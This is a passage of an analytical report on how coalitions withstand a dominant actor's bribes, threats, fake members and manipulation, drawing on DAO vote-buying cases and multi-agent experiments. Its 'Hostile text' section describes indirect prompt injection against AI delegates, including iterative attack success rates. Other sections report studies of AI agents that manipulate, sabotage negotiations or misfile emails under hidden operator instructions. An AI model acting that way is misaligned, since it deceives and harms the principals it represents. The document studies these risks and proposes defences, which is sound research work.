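Suppose the coalition's success would cost the dominant actor 100 units. To make bribery cost that much, a coalition of 65 would need deposits of more than 14 units each, which few members could afford. If all hundred holders joined, 2.4 units each would be enough. Members who leave must also lose their deposits, even if the coalition then collapses. Otherwise the members who bring it down would get their deposits back, and token bribes would again be enough to break the coalition.

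Dal Bó reaches a similar result for voters who care about their own votes as well as the committee's decision, such as legislators who answer to their constituents. He also finds that voters can make bribery as expensive as they like by agreeing beforehand to fine those who side with the outsider and reward those who do not. They would need a lot of money and perfect enforcement, and he suggests that political parties partly provide the enforcement. A coalition can use escrow for enforcement, but its members still have to find the money.

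Adding members to a coalition can make some kinds of bribery cheaper. Newman argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that small participants in a blockchain can be cheaper to corrupt because each one's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds. Similarly, if success is worth a net 2 to a member of a large coalition, and the member thinks it has an 8 per cent chance of being pivotal, it expects to lose only 0.16 by leaving.

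The coalition could also make counter-offers. A sponsor could promise that if the coalition breaks up, everyone who stayed will get a bonus. The dominant actor would then have to beat the bonus for each member it approached, just as it has to cover a deposit. The sponsor would pay nothing if the promise kept the coalition together, but members would believe it only if the sponsor could pay as many as 59 people. In a coalition of 65, the sponsor would need 59 units in reserve for every 7 that the dominant actor had to spend. In a coalition of 100, it would need 59 for every 42, so a wealthy opponent would have less of an advantage.

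Another defence is to change the rules after the offer arrives. Warren Buffett imagined a billionaire who promises $1 billion to whichever party delivers the most votes for a campaign-finance bill, payable only if the bill fails. The Bangor Daily News objected that party leaders would keep the bill from a vote. In Dal Bó's model, members who have heard an offer may vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the outsider's proposal. Every vote would then be decisive, so the outsider would have to compensate everybody in full. But if changing the rule requires unanimity, the outsider can block the change by compensating one member.

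A coalition could similarly let its members suspend exits for three months by secret majority vote. The vote has to be secret because the dominant actor could otherwise bribe members to vote against the suspension too. The coalition could enforce a suspension on money it holds in escrow, but not on servers that a member controls.

### Proof of compliance is also proof for a briber

The coalition's own records may give the dominant actor the proof of defection it needs before paying a bribe. If a smart contract takes the deposit of any member that stops contributing, the public ledger records who left and when. A second smart contract could read that entry and pay the bribe. Better automated checks by the coalition therefore reduce what the dominant actor has to spend on its own checks.

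Hiding exits would make bribery more expensive. If the dominant actor can see only whether the coalition survived, it can't pay tokens to members whose exits made no difference. Dal Bó finds that it then has to fully compensate a bare majority of a committee. In the coalition of 65, it would promise six members slightly more than 2 tokens each, payable if the coalition fell, or about 12 in total.

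A coalition that cannot see which members left cannot confiscate their deposits. If exits are visible, bribing the coalition costs seven times the deposit, which exceeds the cost of 12 under secrecy once the deposit is above about 1.7. Secrecy therefore protects the coalition better unless members can afford deposits larger than that. An auditor in sealed hardware could confiscate deposits without revealing whose they were, and with a deposit of 1, bribing the coalition would then cost about 18.

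Keeping members' choices secret does not prevent conditional bribes if a member can prove that it left the coalition. Secret ballots work because a voter marks the paper alone and takes away no receipt. A firm that stops contributing still has its bank statements and server logs, and it will let the dominant actor's sealed auditor read them to get the bribe. Secrecy is useless in a boycott, because a member leaves by trading with the dominant actor again, so the dominant actor already knows. Unprovable choices are more realistic when members vote on something, such as whether to renew the agreement.

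Even a secret ballot can reveal how members voted if their votes have different weights. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,844 votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. The researchers treated the ballots as secret and used only the totals and each voter's weight. They could still identify at least one person's choice in 81 per cent of the votes and everybody's choice in 29 per cent. Small groups were the most exposed. A coalition that counts computing power would have the same problem. If its published total fell by 1.7 units, anyone could look for the member that had pledged 1.7.

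Breckenridge and colleagues propose adding random error to the published totals while still announcing the correct winner. In their model, this multiplied the cost of bribery by 4.1 on average in votes where at least five voters would have had to switch to change the result. The added error helped little where a few large holders dominated. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that bribing a few voters can be enough when voting power is concentrated. A coalition that relies on two or three large members would be cheap to break with bribes, whatever it published.

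### Votes that people have actually bought

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) provide the best evidence that vote-buying by smart contract works. Breckenridge and colleagues value the market for votes in Curve, a financial protocol, at more than $250 million. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites Votium, a marketplace where programs carry out and verify the purchases.

The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports a large blockchain network, described one vote purchase in *DAO Discussion*. During an election for an oversight committee, someone paid a service called LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes attached to tokens worth about $6.5 million. The buyer intended the votes for a candidate who said he had not asked for them. They lifted him into the top five, according to a later post in *DAO Discussion*, but only three candidates won seats. Because the ballot was secret, he could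 not verify that the votes had gone to him.

In a later election for Arbitrum's Security Council, the security firm blockful bought votes through the same service and announced within minutes that it was running a stress test, according to blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*. Other voters had held votes in reserve and used them to push blockful out of the six winning places. A coalition that learns of a bribe in time could similarly call on reserve members. The Arbitrum voters might not have had the chance to respond if blockful had kept quiet.

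Both buyers paid for votes whether or not the votes proved decisive, so these cases don't test the theory that bribery becomes almost free when payment depends on a vote being pivotal. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a working demonstration of secret vote-buying, in which secure hardware holds the key to a blockchain account. The owner can rent out the account's vote and cannot override the renter, and the public ledger shows no direct trace of the deal. A voting system could guard against this by requiring proof that each owner has direct, unrestricted knowledge of their account's key.

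Most participants in the Arbitrum discussion opposed a ban on vote-buying, many of them because they thought purchases would continue in secret. A ban would be easier to enforce in a coalition of known firms, whose agreement could require any member that takes a bribe to forfeit its deposit. In many countries, the coalition could also sue an outsider who paid a member to break a valid contract. But some bribes would look like ordinary business. If a cloud provider offers returning customers a large discount, the coalition may struggle to prove that the discount is payment for leaving.

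### Threats and the rush to commit

A threat can break a coalition in the same way, and a successful threat takes even fewer resources than a successful bribe because the dominant actor doesn't have to carry it out. Suppose the dominant actor announces that it will automatically cut off the first ten holders to sign, which would make each of them lose 3 units. Joining is worth only 2 units, so nobody wants to be among the first ten, and the coalition never starts. The dominant actor needs the capacity to punish only ten holders, instead of sixty.

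Secret sign-up would prevent the dominant actor from identifying the first ten to join. The coalition could also promise to compensate them. This would cost 30 units, or 0.5 for each of sixty contributors, who would still gain 1.5 each. But if the coalition failed, the first ten would need a sponsor to pay them.

Holders may doubt the threat, because cutting off customers is expensive and gains the dominant actor little once the coalition has formed. Automation is meant to remove this doubt by suspending accounts without any further decision. A program on the dominant actor's own servers is weak evidence that it will carry out the threat, since it can switch the program off. It would be more convincing if the dominant actor put money in escrow that it would lose if it failed to punish the signers. Immunity from lawsuits makes its promises of payment less believable, but it makes its threats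 more believable because the victims cannot sue.

If a threat is already in place, each holder has to weigh it before signing, but a threat made after sixty holders have irrevocably bound themselves comes too late to deter them. Both sides therefore want to commit first, and the dominant actor has the advantage of being able to decide alone.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a June 2026 paper by DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict, describes how prior commitments can stop two AI agents from reaching a deal. Before they bargain, each may bind itself to limits on what it will accept, such as never taking less than half. If one commits to demanding 50 per cent and the other 70 per cent, no deal is possible, and each does whatever it said it would do without one, which may be to fight.

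An agent may also refuse to find out what the other has committed to. A commitment cannot influence an agent that does not see it, so the other side gains nothing by making one for that purpose. But if both refuse to look, each can commit to a demand that the other will never accept.

Suppose the coalition and the dominant actor are dividing 100 units. If neither commits early, they split the sum equally. If only one commits, it demands and gets 70, and if both do, they fight and end up with 10 each. Committing is better for each side when the other is less than 50 per cent likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases and lose a fifth of the total value on average. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that agents will reach an equilibrium or judge each other's plans correctly, so the real losses could be larger.

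His model includes only two agents, assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and leaves out reputation, so it describes the danger more than it measures it. It does let agents make partial commitments early and settle the details later, when they know more. They can also commit to programs that respond to each other. For example, each side's program could replace clashing demands with an equal split if the other side's program contains the same clause. Without that condition, the dominant actor could lock in a demand for 70 and rely on the coalition's program to give way.

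## Infiltrating and manipulating the coalition's tools

Bribes and threats influence members who still decide for themselves. The dominant actor can also weaken the coalition from within by joining under false names, planting a member, misleading the delegates, or gaining control of the mediator, the auditor or the servers they all run on.

### Fake members

Suppose an assurance contract takes effect once sixty holders sign, and the dominant actor secretly controls ten of the sixty signers. The contract takes effect, which ends the right to a refund. The fifty real members contribute 1 unit each, the fake ones contribute nothing, and the effort fails because it is ten contributions short. The real members lose 50 units and miss out on the surplus of 240 that sixty real contributors would have produced. If only the fifty real members had signed, they would have lost nothing, because the refund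 applies whenever the number of signatures, real or fake, is below the threshold.

An effort that needs all sixty members would have failed with just one fake member. Ten fake members make the failure harder to repair, because the coalition must quickly find ten replacements.

To withstand ten fake members, the coalition needs 70 signatures. If it expects one signature in six to be false however many it collects, it needs 72. But the dominant actor can work out from a published threshold how many identities to create, and it can defeat any margin by creating one more fake identity than the margin allows for. The protection therefore depends on how much each identity costs. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero. Posing as an AI holder takes more, such as a registered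 company, some servers and a plausible reason to join. A dominant actor can provide all of these or pay existing firms to act as fronts.

If members contribute money, the coalition can count only those who have already paid into escrow. A fake member then has to pay 1 unit, which is as useful as anyone else's. Fake members are therefore mainly a danger to coalitions that rely on work, servers or refusals to trade. Such a coalition can limit its losses by spreading contributions over twelve months. If the ten fake members never deliver, the real ones find out after a month, when they have contributed about 4 units. A patient opponent would have its fake members contribute for eleven months and then stop. By then the opponent would have contributed about 9 units and the fifty real members 46.

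Fake members can also take a sponsor's money. If 49 real holders and ten fake ones sign a contract with a refund bonus of 0.5 units per signer, it fails by one signature and the sponsor owes the dominant actor 5 units for the fake ones.

Suspicion alone makes holders somewhat less willing to sign an assurance contract. If they believe there is a one-in-five chance that false signatures will make the effort fail, each needs a 42 per cent chance of being pivotal before signing, up from one third.

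Where members debate and vote, an actor that can easily create identities can become the majority. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate questions with two possible answers. The group was right 74 per cent of the time with one malicious agent among the ten and still 67 per cent with five, but only 50 per cent, the same as chance, with eight.

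### Planted and turned members

The dominant actor can plant a member in the coalition to gather information, delay the talks, or worsen the terms for the others. The planted member needs only a seat in the talks and a delegate that can obstruct them for plausible reasons. The dominant actor can also recruit a genuine member, which already has a history and a reputation.

In an early test, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had six GPT-4 agents negotiate over a building project with five issues and 720 possible packages. A valid deal had to satisfy at least five parties, including the project's owner and its funder. When every agent was willing to compromise, 81 per cent of games ended in a valid deal. The rate fell to 63 per cent when one agent had instructions to sabotage the talks, and to 58 per cent when those instructions also named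 a party to isolate. When one agent was instead greedy but still sought a deal, the rate was 57 per cent. It fell to 27 per cent when the greedy agent was the project's owner, who wrote the final proposal.

The researchers ran each version only about twenty times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the owner's result suggests that a dominant actor would do better to influence whoever drafts the text than to plant an ordinary member.

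Members who meet repeatedly can learn whom to distrust. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran series of twenty negotiations, each over a new project, among five agents. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, and every negotiation contained a deal that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote. After each negotiation the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and they carried only those scores into the next.

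In the main setting, agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game, but they made little use of this knowledge. When agents had the scores but no advice on using them, 47 to 64.5 per cent of games ended without a deal. Honest agents often held out for better terms even when they trusted the proposer, and one such refusal plus the saboteur's was enough to block a deal. Some voted no because they expected the proposal to fail anyway.

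Clear instructions on how to use the scores helped Grok 4.1 Fast much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other main model. Compared with having no scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Gemini's rose by at most 16 points, and did not rise significantly in the main setting. Random scores produced no significant gain for either model.

Sabotage is not always so effective. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games without trust scores, although about 15 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements were invalid because a party had accepted less than its minimum. Sarker and colleagues ran no games without a saboteur, so it is unclear how many of the failures the saboteur caused and how many came from honest agents bargaining too hard.

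The saboteur's main effect was to use up the one spare vote, so the honest agents had to be unanimous. The same could happen to a text that needs approval from any sixty of the seventy suitable holders. If ten are planted and refuse, the other sixty must all approve, and a text that was almost certain to pass becomes almost certain to fail.

### Why the coalition cannot simply admit honest delegates

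*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a coalition could protect itself by screening delegates for honesty. The study tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings: splitting a sum of tokens, debating, contributing to a common fund, selling a product, rating candidates on a committee, and sorting an inbox. The scenarios varied in whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, what an agent stood to gain, and how far success depended on manipulation.

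They then ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when it had permission. Across the first five settings, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. So a delegate that passes an honesty test in one task may still mislead the others in a different one.

Penalties worked better. In the token game, agents stated how much they valued the tokens and received shares in proportion, so they could get more by exaggerating. When the researchers subtracted 250, more than an agent could gain by lying, from the payoff of any agent that misstated its value, five of the six models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one that did not reason step by step before answering, lied about as often as before. In four other settings, describing an incentive in the instructions without changing the payoffs had little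 effect.

This is a reason for a coalition to require deposits that members forfeit if they are proven to have lied. Instructions that forbade manipulation also reduced it in some settings, but a delegate planted by the dominant actor follows that actor's instructions.

### Hostile text

AI delegates read drafts, emails and attachments from people they have no reason to obey, and they can mistake an instruction hidden in this material for one from their own principal. Researchers call this weakness indirect prompt injection. To exploit it, the dominant actor must get text to a delegate, which it could do through a fake member. The hidden instruction could make the delegate reveal its negotiating limit, vote wrongly or send a false report to the holder.

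*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. The attackers could see the agent's conversation beforehand, which few real opponents could do.

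Even the lowest rate matters to a large coalition. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries once on each of a hundred delegates has a 39 per cent chance of misleading at least one.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can keep revising the hostile text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. Fixed text succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times in response to the agent, it succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five. In live talks, an opponent would often not know whether its text had worked, but it could practise on its own copy of the same model.

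Some agents were much easier to trick into giving a wrong answer than into taking a wrong action. The revised attacks corrupted Sonnet 5's answers on 41 per cent of the relevant tasks but got it to change something in an application on only 8 per cent. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81 and 29 per cent. So a holder that limits what its delegate may do is still exposed if it relies on the delegate's answers about what a draft contains.

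### A mediator or auditor that serves the other side

Every member makes private admissions to the mediator, so the dominant actor would gain more from controlling it than from misleading any one delegate. It could bribe the operator, break into the system or supply the software. Suppose the hundred holders each hope for a settlement worth 3 but would accept 1.5. If the dominant actor learns this from the mediator, it can offer 1.5 each and keep up to 150 units that it might otherwise have conceded.

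A mediator can also tilt the terms without anyone noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, $7,200 in all, among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred the discussions with AI and reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators had influenced the result. The facilitators had no instructions to favour any charity, and the analysis of these shifts was exploratory. A mediator instructed to favour one party might shift the terms further. If sixty contributors were dividing 60 units of work, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would move 3.3 units onto someone else.

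A few lines of hidden instructions can bias a model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain users' posts. The explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one component of the instructions that X gave the model. Outsiders could find the bias because they could query the feature repeatedly and compare its answers. Members of a coalition see only their own private conversations with a mediator, so they would have to pool those conversations to find a similar bias.

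Models differ in whether they carry out such instructions. In Zaman and colleagues' inbox test, an assistant sorted twenty emails for a user while hidden instructions from its operator discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never misfiled these messages. When their instructions permitted it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B misfiled them more often than other messages, by 25 to 72 percentage points. For Llama, the gap was still about 20 points when its instructions expressly forbade misfiling.

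A hostile auditor could clear fake members or accuse honest ones. Suppose a coalition of 65 needs at least 60 contributors and suspends members as soon as they are accused. Six false accusations in the same month would leave it with 59.

### Steering members through what they see

Whoever runs the coalition's software decides what members learn about each other, and can weaken cooperation without making false statements. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, play six games of twenty rounds each, 1,080 times in total. By default, each agent saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round. An operator could let chosen agents see the past moves of chosen others, with up to 90 such links.

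In games where the agents mainly had to coordinate or share discoveries, more visibility helped or made no difference. In a game where each agent could free-ride on a common fund, the group did best when nobody could observe anyone, because agents who saw low contributions copied them. The game closest to the holders' position paid out only if contributions reached a threshold. The group scored 3,628 with no observation links, 3,057 with 40, 3,572 with 70 and 2,793 with all 90, which was 23 per cent lower than with none. Ilami and Heydari suggest that visibility spread free-riding but also helped the agents coordinate to reach the threshold.

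Among networks with 40 links, the worst arrangement in all three games with conflicting interests was two clusters joined by a narrow bridge, which left the group 13 to 33 per cent worse off than the best arrangement. An infiltrator in charge of the members' shared records could therefore publicise every lapse, or divide the members into two camps that rarely see each other. The experiment used one small model, so it is unknown how far this would work on stronger ones.

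### When everyone runs the same model

Many holders may rent their delegates from a few companies, and the dominant actor may be one of those companies. Without infiltrating anything, it could then slow the service at a deadline, change how the model negotiates, or read its customers' conversations with their delegates unless secure hardware prevented this. In a coalition of 65, it could stop the effort by suspending the accounts of six members who had no substitute.

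A shared model is also a risk when its provider is neutral, because the delegates make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured how often copies of one model answered the same questions wrongly, and found an error correlation of 0.70. For n agents whose errors have correlation r, the equivalent number of independent agents is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Ten copies, or even a hundred, are therefore worth about 1.4 independent agents. When the agents came from different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones and a hundred about 2.5. The test used small open models on two-option questions, so the exact values may not carry over to delegates reading a contract. But a misleading clause that gets past one delegate will probably get past most of the others.

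The same is true of hostile text. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures the smallest number of attacks that together defeat most models in a pool, and reports growing evidence that models share weaknesses.

Members could gain some protection by giving their delegates different roles, such as sceptic or specialist. When Begin and colleagues did this with ten copies of one model, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Assigning roles would take almost no effort, but it would not help if the provider itself were hostile.

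### What the defences cost

Requiring each signer to prove its legal identity, owners and trading history makes fake members harder to create. Proof of computing capacity is less useful, because the dominant actor has the most capacity. Identity checks conflict with the secrecy that frightened holders need. A custodian could check the documents privately and publish only the number of verified signers, but this would make its files a more attractive target. A little distrust of the custodian is also enough to keep hesitant holders out.

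*Deliberative Curation* describes a way to limit fake members' influence without identifying them. New identities start with the lowest voting weight and gain more only after established members approve their work. If a new member has a quarter of a full vote, ten fake members have 2.5 votes between them. This method cannot protect a coalition at its founding, when every member is new.

**Several mediators.** Suppose each mediator independently has a 10 per cent chance of being under the dominant actor's control. If the coalition uses three and adopts only terms that at least two propose, the chance that the dominant actor controls a majority falls to 2.8 per cent. But if every member shares its secrets with all three, the chance that at least one leaks rises to 27 per cent. Adding mediators reduces the risk of bias but increases the risk of leaks, unless members divide their secrets among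 them.

Both figures depend on the mediators failing independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote of five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Mediators should at least come from different companies and run on different clouds.

**Open code.** If the mediator's program and instructions are public, members can check them for hidden preferences like those in X's feature. Members still need attestation that the published program is the one running, and the opponent also gets an exact copy to practise against.

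**Human sign-off** is one of the cheapest defences. If reading a draft costs each holder 0.01 units, a hundred holders can read the final text for 1 unit in total, or five successive drafts for 5 units, about 2 per cent of the surplus. They have to read the text itself, not a delegate's summary.

**Distrust of obstructive members.** Trust scores can hurt honest members who bargain hard. In one condition that Sarker and colleagues tested, Gemini agents scored each other against a fixed list of behaviours. Only 27 to 30 per cent of the votes on distrusted members' proposals concerned the saboteur, and most of the others concerned honest hard bargainers. Expelling members on such evidence would help the saboteur by removing honest members.

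**Small trusted cells.** A coalition of 100 could form ten cells of ten, each recruiting people its members already know and negotiating through one representative. A planted member would then learn nine names instead of 99. If the members of a cell also agreed to cover each other's shortfalls, each of the other nine would have to contribute an extra 0.11 units for one fake member, which would give them good reason to vet newcomers. However, a representative won over by the dominant actor can compromise ten pledges at once, and isolated clusters did badly in Ilami and Heydari's experiment. Sharing the coalition's overall totals with every cell might reduce the problem of isolation.

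### Which coalitions can afford to defend themselves

As with bribery, deposits and spare members work best together. Suppose the dominant actor places just enough fake members to leave 59 real contributors, who each lose 1 unit. The coalition divides the forfeited deposits among them. The table shows how large each deposit must be to repay them fully, and the total cost to members of locking up that money for a year at 5 per cent interest.

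| Signatures required | Fake members needed to defeat it | Deposit that repays the real contributors | Yearly interest on all deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 59 | 177 |
| 65 | 6 | 9.8 | 32 |
| 80 | 21 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 100 | 41 | 1.4 | 7 |

A coalition with no spare members can't realistically protect itself with deposits. With 80 signatures, interest on the deposits takes less than 5 per cent of the surplus, and an attack costs the dominant actor 59 units in lost deposits. The dominant actor might still pay that if the coalition's success would cost it 100 units. Deterring it would then take deposits of about 4.8 units each, which would cost 19 units in interest. The twenty spare members should contribute only when someone defaults, or the coalition would waste another 20 units a year.

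A coalition is easier to infiltrate than to defend when it recruits strangers, keeps their names secret, asks for no deposit and needs every member to sign. A boycott organised this way is the most exposed, because a front company for the dominant actor can promise to stop trading with that actor and lose nothing by breaking the promise. Defence is the easier task when members know each other, pay money into escrow, keep reserves and run their AI delegates on several models that the dominant actor doesn't control.

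Deposits do little against spying, since a planted member that pays on time and votes with the majority never forfeits one. A coalition that depends on surprise, or whose members would suffer if the dominant actor learned their names, has to assume that the dominant actor will find out. A group paying for a lawsuit has much less to hide, because it needs only money and will have to state its case publicly anyway.
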